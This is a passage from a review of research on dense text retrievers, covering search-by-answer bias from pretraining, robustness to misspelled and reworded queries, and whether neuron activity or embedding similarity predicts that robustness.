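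Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested this in eight retrievers, including DPR, Contriever and two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, which is built on a large language model. They paired each question with two short sentences that differed only in the answer. One contained the standard answer from a database of facts, and the other contained an alternative of the same type. They applied the language model's original output layer to each retriever's vectors to measure how much more probability it assigned to the standard answer than to the alternative. If the retriever's choice depended only on the subject and the relation, this difference would not affect it.

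In every retriever, a bigger difference was associated with a stronger preference for the standard answer. The correlation was weakest in DPR, at 0.21, and strongest in Qwen3-Embedding-4B, at 0.52. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in preference that the model's prior belief accounted for, about 4% and 27%. In a harder test, the sentence with the standard answer was about the wrong relation, while the other sentence was about the right one. The correlations were smaller, between 0.13 and 0.30, but still positive in all eight retrievers.

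Avigad and colleagues used artificial sentences and one-token answers, and they included only cases in which the model already favoured the standard answer. Their results therefore don't show how often the bias affects real searches. But they also found a preference for familiar answers on natural questions that had several correct answers. This supports Reichman and Heck's broader idea that pretraining shapes retrieval. Pretraining doesn't strictly limit retrieval, though, since a retriever can still find a passage containing an answer to which it assigns a low probability.

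### Reworded and misspelled questions

If there are many access routes to a passage, a retriever should find it from differently worded questions. DPR passed one such test on EntityQuestions, doing about as well on birthplaces after training on "What is the birthplace of…?" as after training on "Where was … born?", the wording used in the test. For the other two relations, changing the wording lowered its score by about four percentage points.

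In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on eight retrievers, six of them based on large language models. They changed the questions in five ways and measured the percentage drop in a score that is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results (a fall from 0.50 to 0.40 is a 20% drop).

The models differed most on misspelled queries. On MS MARCO, a small typing error in one word lowered the score of Contriever, a BERT-based model from 2022, by about 42%. Three general-purpose retrievers based on large language models (Qwen3, Linq and GTE) lost only 6–12%. Two models trained for questions that require reasoning lost about 27%, so building a retriever on a large language model doesn't guarantee robustness.

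Newer models had much less of an advantage when the words themselves changed. On MS MARCO, replacing one word with a synonym lowered scores by 22–27%, and paraphrasing the question lowered them by 13–20%. Paraphrasing lowered scores by only about 3% on HotpotQA, where questions average 17.6 words, compared with 6.0 on MS MARCO. Longer questions probably contain enough other clues to make up for a changed word.

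Some of these drops reflect bad rewording. In one of the paper's examples, the program changed "came out" to "arriving out" in a question about the iPhone SE's release, which a person might also struggle to understand. The synonym figures therefore likely overstate how much retrieval worsens when people choose different but natural words.

Larger models in the same family were generally more robust. Misspellings on Natural Questions lowered the score of the smallest Qwen3 retriever, with 0.6 billion parameters, by 17.4% and that of the largest, with 8 billion, by 10.1%. The benefit of size was less consistent for paraphrases.

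People's rewording of questions can also affect a complete question-answering system. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) tested systems in which a language model decides when to search. With Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and Contriever, one version correctly answered 37.6% of the original questions in a dataset of multi-step questions, but only 17.9% of those that people had reworded and 23.0% of misspelled ones. These results don't isolate the effect on the retriever, because a reworded question can also confuse the language model that reads the passages.

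### Whether more active neurons make a retriever more robust

No study seems to link the number of above-threshold neurons in a retriever to how well it handles reworded questions. Reichman and Heck counted neurons but did not vary the wording. Li and colleagues tested different wordings, but they did not examine neurons. Other neuron studies of search models, such as *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) and a later study by Vast and colleagues, look at cross-encoders, which don't have to produce matching vectors for separate texts.

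Results from different studies can't fill the gap. Contriever appears in both Yao and colleagues' neuron counts and Li and colleagues' tests, but one model can't show whether having fewer above-threshold neurons makes a retriever fragile, and its results are mixed. It had fewer of these neurons than BERT and was very sensitive to misspellings, but it was among the most robust models when two words swapped places, losing only about 3% on Natural Questions.

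Li and colleagues did find a promising predictor, the average similarity between a retriever's passage embeddings. Retrievers with more similar embeddings lost more performance when queries contained misspellings or synonyms, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.97 on Natural Questions and MS MARCO. They found no consistent link for paraphrases, and the calculation included only seven retrievers.

They then tested whether spreading the embeddings out would make a retriever more robust. They retrained the smallest Qwen3 model with a penalty for similar embeddings, which lowered the average similarity between passages from 0.801 to 0.139 on a set of financial questions. The retrained model did as well as before on the original questions but was not consistently better on changed ones. Even if neuron counts correlate with robustness, changing them might likewise not improve it consistently, so researchers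 would have to test this by changing the number of contributing neurons during training.
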